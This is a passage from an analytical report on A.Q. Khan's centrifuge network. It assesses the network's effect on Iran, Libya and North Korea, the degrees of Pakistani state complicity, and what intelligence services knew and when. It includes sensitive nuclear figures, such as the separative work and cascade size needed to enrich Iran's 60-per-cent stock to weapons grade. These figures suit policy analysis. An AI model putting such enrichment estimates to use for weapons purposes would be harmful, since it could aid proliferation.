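The countries that managed alone also differ from those that bought. They include West Germany, the Netherlands, France, Japan and Sweden, and even the poorer ones, China and India, had large scientific establishments. Governments that went to Khan may well have done so because they doubted their own engineers. If so, their slow progress reflects that weakness and is little evidence of whether he slowed them further.

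Kemp argues in MIT News' *3 Questions* that engineering is no longer the obstacle. He says the hard part is knowing how to run a research and development programme, and he names Libya and possibly Iraq as states held back by their institutions. His explanation fits Libya very well. But almost any failure could be blamed on bad organisation afterwards, and Kemp gives no way to tell in advance whether the Iran of 1987 would be held back too.

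He makes exceptions for South Africa and Iraq, which he thinks did gain time from the technically sound help of experienced German engineers, some of whom had also worked with Khan. He also warns that hands-on guidance with well-annotated documents could speed up other programmes. Most of what Khan sold was inferior to this kind of help, though Iran did get 13 meetings with the sellers, some of them about technical problems.

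*Early Atomic Energy Commission Studies Show Concern over Gas Centrifuge Proliferation Risk*, from the National Security Archive, describes a study Union Carbide did for the US Atomic Energy Commission early in the centrifuge's history. The company found that even a relatively underdeveloped country could secretly build a centrifuge plant, but would need help from more experienced countries to do it quickly.

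### North Korea's plant

In November 2010, North Korea showed a centrifuge hall at its Yongbyon nuclear complex to a group of American visitors that included Siegfried Hecker, a former director of Los Alamos. Their hosts said the hall held 2,000 centrifuges in six cascades, with a capacity of 8,000 separative work units a year. The visitors could not check that the machines were running. But the claimed capacity, four units a year per machine, is close to what Albright and Hinderstein's figures imply for a P-2. If North Korea used the plant for weapons, it would yield enough uranium for about one and a half bombs a year.

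Counting only P-1 centrifuges, Khan supplied Libya with about ten times as many machines, whole or in parts, as North Korea, but Libya never completed its programme. The goods can hardly explain the different outcomes. North Korea had built plutonium bombs and long-range missiles under sanctions, and it had people who could take a sample apart and work out how to make two thousand more.

Nevertheless, the network probably made more difference to North Korea than to any other customer. Kemp dates North Korea's first tinkering with centrifuges to about 1984. If he is right, the country worked for more than ten years with no known result, then built a plant full of machines resembling the P-2 within about thirteen years of buying centrifuges from the network. The evidence is thin, because no outsider knows how serious the early work was or when the first cascade ran. North Korea might also have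 developed a centrifuge without the network, though a simpler one.

### What a counterfactual can show

Any claim about how Iran's programme would have gone without Khan rests on a comparison with another country, and the result depends heavily on the country chosen. Iran appears to have wasted its money when compared with Australia, but even its poor drawings and used parts look useful next to Libya's ten years of fruitless work with a foreign expert.

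Libya's failure shows that Khan's goods were not enough by themselves, and the countries that succeeded alone show that a state does not always need a smuggler. These comparisons cannot show how many years Iran gained or lost, because that depends on what Iran would have done in 1987 instead of buying from Khan. It might have worked from Zippe's reports and finished sooner. It might have found another supplier, since entities in Russia and China went on helping its nuclear programme throughout the 1990s, according to the Wisconsin Project's *A History of Iran's Nuclear Program*. Or it might have made so little progress that its leaders lost interest.

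The network most likely saved Iran some years at first, then lost it some of that time by tying it to a bad machine. Kemp may be right that the loss was larger than the gain. But Iran already had a small programme of its own when it chose to buy, and it went back to the same sellers in the 1990s after seeing what they had delivered, so its engineers seem to have thought the purchases were worth having.

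### The two programmes in late 2026

The sales determined which centrifuges Iran built. The IR-1 is a copy of the P-1, which Iran Watch traces to a Dutch design called the CNOR, not to the German G-1 that Laufer names. The IR-2m, a later and better machine, derives from the P-2. Iranian engineers replaced the P-2's steel rotor tubes with carbon fibre because maraging steel was hard to make or import. Libya never had the capability to change a design in this way. Iran has since developed further models, such as the IR-6, whose designs are more its own.

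Very few of these machines may still be working. Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, destroying or badly damaging every enrichment plant except one at Isfahan, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections* reports that nuclear facilities were hit again in the war that began on 28 February 2026.

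Iran declared the Isfahan plant to the IAEA on 12 June 2025, the day before the first attacks, and inspectors have never seen it. Diplomats believe it is in a network of tunnels. In November 2026 the agency admitted that it did not know the plant's exact location or "whether it contains nuclear material", according to The Jerusalem Post's *UN nuclear watchdog raises alarm over uninspected Iran uranium enrichment plant*.

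The agency does not know where Iran's enriched uranium is either. It estimates that Iran had 440.9 kilograms enriched to 60 per cent on 13 June 2025, but says it cannot establish the present size, composition or location of the stock (EconoTimes, *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified*, October 2026). If Iran still has all of it, it has enough for nine or ten bombs after further enrichment. Enriching the uranium for one bomb takes about 5,000 separative work units from natural uranium, but only about 70 from 60 per cent, provided the operators have enough material to leave a good deal of uranium-235 in the waste. Even with the inefficient IR-1 centrifuge, a single cascade of about 170 machines could do that work in roughly half a year. A small hidden plant therefore matters much more now than it would have in 2003, when Iran had hardly any enriched uranium.

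North Korea has meanwhile kept building enrichment facilities. The IAEA has had no inspectors there since 2009 and relies on satellite images and published material. In September 2026 it reported a new enrichment building at Yongbyon with room for up to 28 cascades, and said that an expanded annex at a second site, Kangson, had started operating, according to Reuters' *North Korea builds new Yongbyon uranium enrichment facility, IAEA says* (2026). AFP's *N. Korea external works on enrichment facility extension complete* (2026) reports that builders also extended the original Yongbyon plant, starting in mid-September and finishing the outside by late October.

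Outsiders cannot tell whether the new halls hold copies of the P-2 or something better, because photographs show the centrifuges' casings but not their rotors. If the 28 cascades are as large as the six that Hecker's group saw, the new building alone has space for about 9,300 centrifuges, nearly as many as Libya ordered from Khan.

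## Whether the Pakistani state was complicit

The first centrifuges that Khan sold came from the stores of a laboratory that Pakistan's government owned and its army guarded. The government therefore bears some responsibility, but its role could have been anything from ordering the sales to trusting Khan and never checking on him.

### Five degrees of complicity

State complicity is a government's responsibility for a transfer, and it comes in degrees.

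| Degree | What the leaders know and do | Evidence that would point to it |
|---|---|---|
| Ordered | They want the transfer and tell someone to make it | A directive, or payment reaching the treasury or the forces |
| Approved | Someone else proposes it and they agree | Permission for the flight, the visitors or the deal |
| Tolerated | They learn of it and let it go on | Reports reaching the top, followed by no action |
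| Negligently enabled | They don't know, but ordinary checks would have told them | Missing audits, guards who answer to the man they guard |
| None | They keep reasonable checks and are deceived | Working controls that someone evaded, and prompt action on discovery |

Whether the state benefited from a sale is the best evidence of whether its leaders wanted it. The use of state aircraft or army officers is weaker evidence than it looks, because Khan also had legitimate business with both. Proof that leaders knew of a sale would show that they tolerated it rather than negligently missed it, but outsiders usually learn what leaders knew from people with a reason to lie. A government's conduct after discovery is the hardest evidence to interpret, because a government that had ordered the sales would want to silence the seller, but so would an innocent government that was embarrassed and had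 a secret bomb programme to protect.

It is also hard to say who "the state" was between Zia's death in August 1988 and Musharraf's coup in October 1999, when the president, the prime minister and the army chief shared power and undermined one another. Musharraf later told journalists that in those years only the president, the army chief and Khan were privy to the nuclear programme. *Closure of the Pakistan-Based A. Q. Khan Network Case* (Mishra 2006) quotes this remark and cites a Pakistani physicist's statement that the army would not let Prime Minister Benazir Bhutto visit Kahuta. If so, an army chief's consent would be much stronger evidence of state complicity than a prime minister's, provided he gave it as policy. A general who took a bribe to let centrifuges go would have been a second insider betraying the programme.

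In 1991, Pakistan's army chief, Asif Nawaz, may have agreed to a nuclear sale that the state then refused. Several sources reported that Nawaz had agreed with Iran's president, Akbar Hashemi Rafsanjani, to trade nuclear weapons technology for oil. The American ambassador, Robert Oakley, said that Pakistan's president and prime minister then told Rafsanjani they would not carry out the deal, according to *A.Q. Khan and onward proliferation from Pakistan*, a chapter of the London institute's 2007 dossier.

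### Khan's letter, confession and retractions

Khan blamed the generals, then himself, then the generals again, and finally his foreign suppliers. Pollack writes that Khan has made nearly every possible claim about who was responsible.

Khan wrote to his wife on 10 December 2003, the day a Pakistani newspaper reported that the ISI had arrested managers from his laboratory. He expected the government to make him a scapegoat and warned that it might try to get rid of him, to hide the dirty things "they got done by me in connection with Iran, Libya & N. Korea". He gave few details to support this accusation. He blamed the Iranian dealings on General Imtiaz Ali, Benazir Bhutto's defence adviser, who he said had acted "probably with the blessings" of Bhutto and the army chief, General Aslam Beg. He blamed the North Korean dealings on General Jehangir Karamat, army chief from 1996 to 1998. He named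 nobody in connection with Libya, and the only sales he mentioned were of conventional weapons.

When the heads of the ISI and of the Strategic Plans Division, the military body that manages Pakistan's nuclear weapons, confronted Khan at his home, he denied everything. According to *End of AQ network* (2009), a reposted chapter of the same dossier, he then reportedly said that every army chief since Zia had known, and that he would expose them all if he were charged. Meanwhile, the ISI intercepted two letters he was trying to send to Iran. In one, according to Dawn's summary of Musharraf's memoir, Khan asked friends there to keep his name from the inspectors and to blame dead people, as he was doing in Pakistan. On 1 February 2004 he told Musharraf that two of Bhutto's aides, both dead, had persuaded him to help Iran, but he gave in when Musharraf confronted him with the letters.

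A lawyer then negotiated terms under which Khan would sign a confession, ask for clemency and apologise on television, and Musharraf would pardon him. Khan later said that the military had drafted the broadcast and that he had refused to read it until they added the words "in good faith". The phrase appears in the text, in the same sentence as an admission that the activities were unauthorised.

Officials told the press that Khan's signed confession ran to twelve pages and that he accepted full responsibility in it. But in *A.Q. Khan's Thirteen-Page Confession*, which Fox News later published, Khan admits supplying Iran and North Korea and says that somebody above him had approved. Either this is a different document, or the officials left out his defence.

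Khan took back his confession in 2008, according to Truthdig's *A.Q. Khan Takes Back Nuclear Confession*. He said that friends, including the ruling party's Chaudhry Shujaat Hussain, had persuaded him that taking the blame was in the national interest and had promised him his freedom, according to the Indian research centre C3S. In 2010 the Washington Post published an article based on a written statement by Khan, which it had verified he wrote, and he called the article a "pack of lies". By 2011 he was blaming his foreign suppliers for all the sales.

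Jeffrey Lewis, writing for Arms Control Wonk, reasonably concluded that Khan would say just about anything to evade responsibility. The papers still deserve some weight where they hurt Khan or where others can check them.

### The rival accounts

Pakistan's official position is that Khan deceived successive governments, which knew of his corruption and overlooked it because his work was so important. Musharraf conceded in his memoir that this neglect was "apparently a serious mistake". Feroz Khan, the retired brigadier who wrote *Eating Grass*, a history of the Pakistani bomb, also blames a lack of supervision. He told the Los Angeles Times that American warnings were "very vague" and that "there was no real evidence or we would have acted". His "we" reflects that he belonged to the institution he is excusing. A reviewer of his book for the Arms Control Association warns that some readers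 will find his perspective off-putting.

Mishra, writing for an Indian defence institute unlikely to be lenient toward Pakistan, holds that the army and the ISI were complicit throughout. The American political scientist Matthew Kroenig reaches a similar view from theory in *Exporting the Bomb* (2010), which treats transfers like these as state policy. He argues that governments share nuclear technology with countries that share an enemy with them, and are less willing to when they depend on a superpower that objects.

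Other writers judge the state's complicity separately for each sale. Hassan Abbas, who took part in the investigation of Khan while serving as a Pakistani police officer, does so in a book that Open Magazine reviewed under the title *The Paradoxical State*.

| Account | Iran, late 1980s | Iran, mid-1990s | North Korea | Libya |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pakistan's public account | Deceived | Deceived | Deceived | Deceived |
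| Khan's papers of 2003–04 | Ordered by Bhutto's adviser | Covered by the earlier order | Approved by the army chief | Cleared by the prime minister, he was told |
| The 2007 dossier | No clear directive | No clear directive | Leaders probably knew | Private business |
| Abbas | Army chief's sanction | Khan alone | State barter in 1994, Khan alone later | Khan alone |
| Mishra | Army and ISI complicit | Army and ISI complicit | Army and ISI complicit | Army and ISI complicit |

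The accounts differ most over Iran in the late 1980s and over North Korea, where named generals come into the story.

### Iran in the late 1980s

Iran first asked Pakistan for nuclear technology through official channels in the mid-1980s. Zia's aides say he told his programme managers to "play around" with the Iranians "but not to yield anything substantial at any cost". In 1987 the two countries' atomic energy commissions signed an agreement on peaceful cooperation, under which Pakistan would train at least six Iranians. The aides have reason to protect Zia's memory, but their account is plausible because he was a devout Sunni dealing with a Shia revolutionary government and he depended on American aid. It also fits the fact that Iran then bought drawings from Khan's associates in Dubai. A Pakistani government that wanted to sell could have done so directly, though it might have preferred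 to hide behind a trading company.

Khan gives a later date for the order. He wrote that early in 1989 Beg asked him to help Iran develop a nuclear capability so that Iran would shield Pakistan from the United States. By his account, he replied that he would need the government's permission, and Imtiaz then told him to box up the components of two discarded P-1 centrifuges with two sets of drawings and hand them to Bhutto's dentist, Dr Niazi.

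Albright and Brannan, in *The Price of Getting Documents from A.Q. Khan*, object that the network made its deal with Iran in 1987, two years before the alleged order. Khan was careless with dates, and the same statement puts the Iranian revolution in 1985, six years late. But a wrong year alone would not explain the discrepancy, because he tied the order to Bhutto's government, which took office only in December 1988.

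Khan's story may be partly true of a different shipment. He believed that one of the two sets went to Libya, which did receive P-1 drawings and some components in January 1991. An order from Bhutto's adviser in 1989 or 1990 would fit that delivery much better than the Iranian one Khan used it to explain. This is only a possibility, because the claim that the adviser gave the order rests on Khan's word.

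In its account for foreign governments, the ISI said that KRL gave Iran drawings and components on the "decision/approval/directive" of Imtiaz, which contradicts the televised claim that nobody ever authorised anything. But the ISI's account follows Khan's statement closely, even repeating the remark that nobody had seriously believed the buyers would succeed, so it is hardly independent confirmation. The army also had nothing to lose by blaming Imtiaz, who had died in 2003.

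People other than Khan have also implicated Beg. Oakley and Henry Rowen, an American assistant secretary of defense, said Beg had threatened to give Iran nuclear technology if Washington cut off arms sales. Two former Pakistani officials said that in 1989 Rafsanjani asked Bhutto to approve a deal Beg had begun, and that she refused both men. Beg denies authorising any transfer. He says the Iranians approached Bhutto with an offer of $4 billion and would have paid $6 billion or more.

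Khan's boldest claim is that Beg promised Iran finished bombs in return for ten years of Pakistan's defence budget. He wrote that Ali Shamkhani, an Iranian commander, flew to Islamabad to collect them. In the Washington Post's 2010 article *Khan's Story*, Shamkhani tells the chairman of Pakistan's joint chiefs that he has come for "the promised nuclear bombs", and the chairman puts him off. The Post could not confirm the promise. At the mid-1990s rate of about $3 billion a year, ten years of the defence budget would have been about $30 billion, five times the figure Beg mentioned. Albright and Brannan add that Pakistan then had little weapons-grade uranium and considered its few bombs essential to its survival.

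Beg probably wanted a deal with Iran, but no known delivery resulted from one. The drawings and sample parts reached Iran while Zia was in power, and the next known shipments came in 1994, after Beg had retired. The present evidence suggests that Beg tried to make selling to Iran state policy and the politicians stopped him, while the 1987 sale went through because nobody was watching Khan's associates in Dubai.

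### Iran in the mid-1990s

Khan's explanation of the second sale to Iran is damaging to him because, by his own account, nobody gave fresh permission for it. He wrote that Tahir had asked KRL for old P-1 components and that "I allowed it as it was earlier sanctioned by Gen. Imtiaz and the Government". He also put the quantity at 200 sets of parts, whereas Iran acknowledged 500.

Some evidence suggests that people above Khan supported the sale to Iran. Bhutto, who became prime minister again in 1993, reportedly knew of nuclear discussions with Iran during both her terms, and her advisers reportedly encouraged meetings between Khan and the Iranians. Mishra cites a report that Brigadier Iqbal Tajwar, KRL's head of security, helped arrange the shipments. But Abbas thinks the army did not approve the sale, because by then Pakistan and Iran were on opposite sides in Afghanistan.

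The best evidence of toleration concerns President Ghulam Ishaq Khan, who was no relation of the scientist. In 1989 the head of the ISI told him that A.Q. Khan was meeting "suspicious characters" in Dubai. The president warned A.Q. Khan to be careful and to stay clear of the ISI. *End of AQ network* allows that the president may have condoned the exports, or may have feared that an inquiry would disrupt the smuggled imports that KRL still needed. The second explanation is more plausible, because he had arranged the programme's secret funding as finance minister and may not have known about the exports. Even so, he had alerted the suspect, and the network negotiated its next Iranian deal in Dubai four years later.

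### North Korea

Prime ministers and army chiefs approved Pakistan's missile trade with North Korea, generals travelled with Khan to negotiate it, and North Korean engineers came to Kahuta to teach KRL's staff to build the missile. Khan says that most of these engineers worked in the two machine shops that also made centrifuge parts. The dispute is about whether anyone above him approved supplying North Korea with centrifuges.

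Khan says that Karamat agreed to help North Korea with enrichment in return for money. By his account, the army owed the North Koreans payments for the missile project in 1996. Somebody at headquarters advised their representative, General Kang, to give a suitcase containing half a million dollars to General Ziauddin, who was helping to run the deal. Ziauddin told the army chief, Abdul Waheed, and they returned it. Karamat, then Waheed's chief of general staff, heard of this and asked Khan to get him the same money for secret army funds. After becoming army chief, he asked for more, and the North Koreans offered $2.5 million if Pakistan would help them with enrichment. Khan says that after Karamat agreed, KRL handed over 20 old P-1 centrifuges and four P-2s, and that he himself took the cash to Karamat at Army House.

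Karamat told Fox News that the allegation was "preposterous, false and a malicious fabrication". Khan does not mention that Karamat, as army chief in 1996, ordered the first investigation of KRL's purchasing and finances, which would have been risky if he had a secret to hide there. The investigation also gave Khan a grudge against him. On the other hand, Khan was accusing a living man who was well placed to respond, and his story is full of details that other living officers could contradict.

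The July 1998 letter that Khan passed to the journalist Simon Henderson mentions the same $3 million. The match proves little, since Khan supplied both. But an American intelligence official told reporters that the letter contained accurate details known to only a handful of people, according to The National. A specialist's unsigned analysis in Arms Control Wonk's *Memo from Jon Byong Ho* (2011) points out passages that hurt Khan's case. The letter's writer treats Khan as in charge of the shipments and accuses the ISI of obstructing the trade, and even of trying to kill Kang and killing his wife by mistake. Someone forging a letter to blame the army would hardly have shown the army's own intelligence service opposing the deal.

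The specialist accepts the letter as genuine but thinks the payments were bribes, because they went to two individuals and were made partly in diamonds and rubies. If so, Karamat acted as a corrupt officer, and showing that the army had decided to arm North Korea would require more evidence. Khan said the money went to "secret army funds," which would tie the payments more closely to state policy, but nobody else has confirmed that such funds received any of it.

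The army's leadership knew something of the nuclear dealings with North Korea by 1999. Musharraf wrote that early that year, as army chief, he learned that North Korean nuclear experts posing as missile engineers had received secret briefings at KRL. He summoned Khan, who denied it, and took no further action against him. Khan says that Musharraf had the North Koreans sent home within three days, which suggests that Musharraf disapproved. General Khalid Kidwai, the head of the Strategic Plans Division, contradicted Musharraf's account, saying that senior commanders knew nothing about the nuclear dealings until 2000.

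The evidence supports something between toleration and approval by at least one very senior officer, but not an order. This is the strongest of the four cases for complicity.

### Libya

Khan is the only source for the claim that anyone in government approved the Libyan sales, and his account is second-hand. He wrote that Niazi told him the prime minister had cleared them. Khan also claims that Colonel Gaddafi supported the Bhutto family financially during Zia's rule. That would explain a debt to Libya, and the ISI blamed the "personal obligations of previous governments". Benazir Bhutto was in office for part of the negotiations that led to Libya's first purchase and again when Libya revived its programme in 1995. She lost power in 1996, before Libya received any complete centrifuges.

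Pakistan had no alliance with Libya and no weapons to get from it. Relations had been poor since Zia hanged Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, and recovered only when Musharraf visited in 2000. Libya received its sample P-2s that same year, but nobody has produced evidence connecting the visit with the delivery. The warhead papers are the clearest evidence of a private sale. A government might sell its bomb design, but it would not let a trader in Dubai include it in a centrifuge order, especially after September 2001, when Pakistan had just become an American ally again.

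Kroenig's theory also fits the Libyan case badly. By his reasoning, Pakistan, which had just come to depend on Washington, should have been less willing to arm an enemy of the United States, but the network was busiest in those years.

### "He could not have done it without the army"

Mishra gives the usual form of this argument: the army guarded Pakistan's nuclear sites under ISI oversight, so it is "inconceivable" that Khan shipped equipment abroad without official approval. This reasoning holds only if the goods passed through the army's hands, the soldiers who handled them knew what they were, and their commanders knew too.

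The army's role in moving the goods varied by buyer. North Korea's machines went by air, either on aircraft connected with Pakistan's air force or, according to Khan, on the North Koreans' own plane after it had unloaded missile parts. The containers for Iran also had to leave Pakistan by some route, but most of Libya's P-2 parts never entered the country.

It is much less certain that the soldiers knew. Army headquarters chose the officers posted to KRL, but they reported to Khan. Most had retired or were about to, and they kept the benefits of the post only as long as he found them useful. Their job was to keep foreign spies out, and nobody had told them to watch Khan. KRL also made anti-tank missiles and traded in conventional arms, so a crate leaving for Pyongyang was not unusual. In 2000, after a foreign tip-off, Pakistani intelligence officers raided a chartered C-130 that was about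 to leave for North Korea. They found nothing, apparently because somebody had warned Khan. The need for a surprise raid suggests that officials did not routinely inspect such cargo, although Khan claims that security staff always checked it. But the warning suggests that he had a friend among the few officials who knew of the raid.

Even guards who knew about the exports may not have told headquarters. If Tajwar helped with the shipments to Iran, a brigadier was complicit. But he answered to Khan, so showing that the state was complicit would require evidence that he or someone like him told a superior who did not answer to Khan.

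The case against the state is strongest on the North Korean visitors. The Quint points out that the military leadership must have given permission for North Korean nuclear scientists to be at Khan Research Laboratories (KRL) in 1999, since the visit exposed foreigners to highly sensitive information. The army could answer that it thought it had admitted missile engineers because Khan had misled it about who they were. But the army was negligent to let citizens of a state that wanted the bomb work beside Pakistan's centrifuges for years, regardless of what any shipments contained.

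### "The army gained nothing, so it did not know"

Defenders of the army argue that it had no motive, and in Libya's case it did not. The $100 million that Libya agreed to pay was about 3 per cent of one year's Pakistani defence budget in the mid-1990s. The Iranian money does not seem to have reached the state either. The ISI traced part of it to an account under the fictitious name Haider Zaman, which Khan and Tahir could both draw on. The ISI had an interest in finding that the money had gone to individuals, but no one has shown that any of it went to the treasury.

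The North Korean case is different because Pakistan did get missiles. Pakistan's foreign reserves covered only three weeks of imports in 1996, and many analysts doubt that it could have paid cash. Pakistan says it paid $210 million for the whole package, and according to C3S, Kidwai repeated that this was a state contract for cash. The figure is believable. Reports put the order at 12 to 25 missiles. Even at $6 million each, a price quoted for a longer-range North Korean model, 25 missiles would have cost $150 million, leaving $60 million for the technology. The total was about a quarter of what Pakistan spent on arms imports at the time.

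So Pakistan could have paid, but not necessarily for everything. The unnamed specialist thinks Pakistan may have bought the missiles for cash but probably did not pay cash for the factory to make them. In the 1998 letter, the writer asks for the agreed documents and components to go back on the plane that brings the missile parts.

Khan had his own reason to offer the North Koreans more in the missile deal. Their missile became KRL's Ghauri, which he tested in April 1998, a year before the rival PAEC could field one. He also claims that the North Koreans taught his staff to make krytrons, the fast switches used to detonate nuclear weapons. If that is true, the state's bomb programme gained from the exchange, whether or not the army had agreed to it.

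The last step in the argument is the weakest. If the army gained nothing from a sale, it probably didn't order it, but it could still have known about it and done nothing. The army benefited from Khan's main job, enriching uranium for Pakistan's bombs, and risked losing that benefit if it investigated him. Mian (2007), in *A review of Nuclear Black Markets*, suggests that Pakistan's leaders may have chosen not to ask, so that they could deny all knowledge if Washington produced evidence. The president's warning to Khan in 1989 fits this well. Leaders who deliberately avoid finding out are more to blame than careless ones, even if they can truthfully say that nobody told them.

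### The corruption inquiry and the removal of 2001

Governments before Musharraf's had also looked into Khan's affairs. Karamat's 1996 investigation met resistance from Khan and his supporters, and the politicians soon dropped it. In 1998 Prime Minister Nawaz Sharif, under American pressure, ordered an audit of Khan's finances. The ISI collected hundreds of pages on his property and bank accounts, but again no action followed. The PAEC and some of its younger scientists on loan to KRL had also complained repeatedly, to no effect.

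After the coup, Musharraf set up the National Accountability Bureau to recover stolen public money. In 2000 the intelligence services investigated Khan's purchases and businesses and wrote a secret 120-page report. It covered houses, $8 million in bank accounts and a $10 million hotel in Timbuktu. Someone on a government salary could not have acquired such wealth honestly, and there was easily enough evidence to justify a prosecution.

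A former case manager at the bureau said that indicting a national hero was beyond its political power. A trial would have exposed nuclear secrets and the foreigners who had helped Pakistan evade export controls. It might also have implicated past or serving officials. Only this last reason bears on complicity, and it is weak evidence, because the officials could have had ties to the network's customers or merely taken a share of the kickbacks on Pakistan's own imports.

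By then the suspicions about Khan went beyond money. American officials had reportedly given Pakistan photographs of centrifuges on their way to North Korea, which led to the failed raid on the C-130. In the autumn of 2000 the ISI reported that Khan was trying to arrange a secret flight with "refuelling stops both ways" at Zahedan, an Iranian city near the border and known for smuggling. Although new rules required him to get approval for all foreign travel, he refused to discuss the trip, which exhausted Musharraf's patience.

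Musharraf let Khan's contract run out in March 2001 and made him an adviser with the rank of federal minister. At the retirement banquet, he praised Khan's team for creating Pakistan's nuclear capability "literally out of nothing". Musharraf had seized power in a military coup seventeen months earlier, and he may have treated Khan gently to avoid a fight with someone so popular. He may also have done so because the government had something to hide, and the removal alone is not evidence for one explanation over the other.

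Musharraf's later conduct is harder to excuse. There is no sign that he knew about Libya before the autumn of 2003, so Mishra goes a little too far in arguing that if Musharraf's government knew of Khan's unauthorised dealings in 2000, it is responsible for what followed, including the sale of the warhead papers to Libya. But after the report on the North Korean experts, the photographs and the Zahedan flight, Musharraf had good reason to suspect exports as well as theft. He took the laboratory away from Khan, but Khan kept his contacts in Dubai and the loyalty of many of his old staff. In 2002 Khan travelled to Mali and other African countries with several senior people from KRL, and nobody in Islamabad stopped them.

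## What intelligence services knew and when

When Khan toured Africa with his old colleagues in 2002, Musharraf's government could still say that it had only suspicions about exports. By March of that year, however, British analysts had traced Khan's business to Dubai and Malaysia and knew that Tahir was helping to run it. Khan's associates had already been selling centrifuge technology for fifteen years by then, and the CIA had heard in 1989 about his help to Iran.

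### Clues, judgements and something to act on

A clue is a report that points to a sale but has other plausible explanations, or that rests on a single source nobody can check. An assessed judgement is a conclusion that analysts reach by comparing several reports and are willing to put in writing for ministers. In Britain, the Joint Intelligence Committee (JIC) makes these judgements.

A government needs more specific information to act on a sale than to know that it happened. A customs officer needs the name of a ship and its sailing date, and a diplomat needs evidence he can show to a president without exposing its source. A government can therefore be sure of a sale for years without being able to seize the goods or present evidence of the sale.

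### The Dutch and the CIA

According to Laufer's chronology for the Carnegie Endowment (2005), Dutch intelligence was monitoring Khan soon after he joined FDO because he kept asking about technical matters unrelated to his own projects. This is hard to reconcile with the Dutch government's account, in which the BVD checked its records on him in 1972 and made a second inquiry only in October 1975. It is also odd that Khan could spend 16 days alone with the German designs in 1974 if anyone was watching him closely.

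Ruud Lubbers, who was economics minister in 1975 and prime minister in 1986, later blamed the Americans for Khan's escape. According to Dawn's *Dutch let Khan go at CIA's request*, he told Dutch radio in August 2005 that the CIA's message had been "give us all the information but do not hold that man", because the agency wanted to follow Khan and learn more. Expatica's *CIA asked us to let nuclear spy go* (2005) dates the CIA's two requests to 1975 and 1986, while Laufer puts them in the late 1970s and early 1980s. Stop Wapenhandel, a Dutch group opposed to the arms trade, notes that in December 2004 The New York Times had reported similar requests, one in the late 1970s and one in the 1980s.

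Lubbers's dates make more sense than a request in the late 1970s. Khan left the Netherlands for Pakistan in December 1975, so a later request would have mattered only if he came back on a visit. Prosecutors dropped the case in 1986. But Lubbers held high office on both occasions and had a motive to attribute the decision to Washington. The prosecutors also had their own reasons to drop the case, and Rediff reported that the State Department declined to comment. Lubbers's claim is plausible but unproven.

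If the Americans were following Khan in 1975, he was only a buyer then and had sold nothing to anyone. In September 1980 American diplomats still treated the affair as a question of Pakistan's imports. *The Khan Affair* (1980), a confidential cable from the US Embassy in The Hague, identified the supplier of some 6,500 hard metal tubes that had left the Netherlands. The embassy copied the cable to its counterparts in Islamabad, New Delhi and four European capitals.

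The Dutch were slow to follow up even the evidence they had. A BVD officer heard Veerman's detailed account in September 1976, but the service's files contain no further interview until July 1979, when Veerman handed over his letters from Khan and a tape of a telephone call. In May 1984, after an Amsterdam court had convicted Khan, somebody noted on the file that no proper record of the 1976 conversation could be found, according to Ministerie van BZK.

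### Iran in 1989 and the Iraqi memo

Two former American officials told the Los Angeles Times that they had read reports to the CIA in 1989 that Khan was giving Iran centrifuge designs and parts. The reports were correct and came only two years after the deal in Dubai. American officials had another warning from General Beg, who threatened that Pakistan would help Iran.

Robert Einhorn, a senior counter-proliferation official at the State Department, read about the Iranian link when he started there in 1991. He said that he and his colleagues thought it "had fallen off during the 1990s" and that Iran was mainly looking to Russia. American officials had correctly suspected the link in 1989, but they had largely dropped that suspicion by the time of the larger sale, when the network delivered parts for 500 centrifuges to Iran between 1994 and 1996.

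European services were better placed. Corera found that they monitored the telephones and order books of Khan's suppliers, and one supplier told him he knew every deal he did with Khan was watched. Corera thinks the services should have noticed that these men had begun to supply other countries. That is a fair criticism, though an order book would show only that goods had left for Dubai, and goods bound for Pakistan also went through Dubai.

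In 1995 UN inspectors in Iraq found a memo recording an offer, made in Khan's name, to sell bomb designs. Unlike most clues about him, it was on paper, and agencies could use it without having to protect a source. But the sale never took place, so there was no shipment to trace or equipment to inspect, and the inspectors left Iraq without settling whether the offer was genuine.

### North Korea and Talbott's lunch

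In late 1998 American intelligence picked up evidence that Khan was trading enrichment technology to North Korea for missiles, and State Department officials added it to a highly classified chronology of his activities. The evidence came quickly, since the transfers had probably begun in about 1997. It may have helped that the services were already watching North Korea's missile trade. The JIC had identified North Korea as a major missile exporter in February 1992, and photographs showed that Pakistan's Ghauri missile was almost identical to the North Korean No Dong, which gave the services reason to wonder what Pakistan was providing in return.

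In January 1999, Strobe Talbott, the American deputy secretary of state, asked Prime Minister Nawaz Sharif at a lunch in Islamabad to stop the illicit nuclear trade and end the deals with North Korea. Sharif answered that Pakistan bought conventional military equipment from North Korea and that "Nothing nuclear is taking place." Talbott described the request in a memoir, and a second American who was present confirmed it to the Los Angeles Times.

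Talbott did not mention Khan by name, although the second official said it was clear whom he meant. Former Pakistani officials say that the Americans never provided hard information on which they could have acted, and that complaint seems justified for this lunch. Talbott had enough information to protest, but he apparently gave Sharif nothing that would have helped him overrule a national hero, or embarrassed him if he was being dishonest. The warning may still have had some effect, since Musharraf, then army chief, says he questioned Khan early that same year about North Korean visitors to KRL.

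### What the British concluded about Libya

The dates are much firmer for Libya because of the 2004 *Review of Intelligence on Weapons of Mass Destruction*, usually called the Butler Report. The review committee, made up of Privy Counsellors, compared the Joint Intelligence Committee's assessments with what inspectors later found. The review committee wrote that there had been "intermittent clues" during the 1990s that Khan was discussing nuclear sales, and that by early 2000 it was clear that these were not isolated incidents.

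| JIC assessment | What the analysts concluded | What was happening, as later established |
|---|---|---|
| April 2000 | Someone linked to Khan was supplying enrichment equipment to at least one Middle Eastern customer, thought to be Libya | Libya had been receiving P-1s since 1997 |
| September 2000 | The network was expanding to mass-produce parts for large cascades | Libya received two sample P-2s that month and then ordered thousands |
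| March 2002 | Khan was running the network from outside Pakistan, through associates in Dubai, and had production facilities in Malaysia | SCOPE had signed its contract three months earlier |
| July 2002 | The network was central to every part of Libya's nuclear weapons programme | Libya had received the warhead papers in late 2001 or early 2002 |
| January 2003 | The progress Libya might make with the network's help was a particular concern | P-2 parts had begun arriving in December, without rotors |

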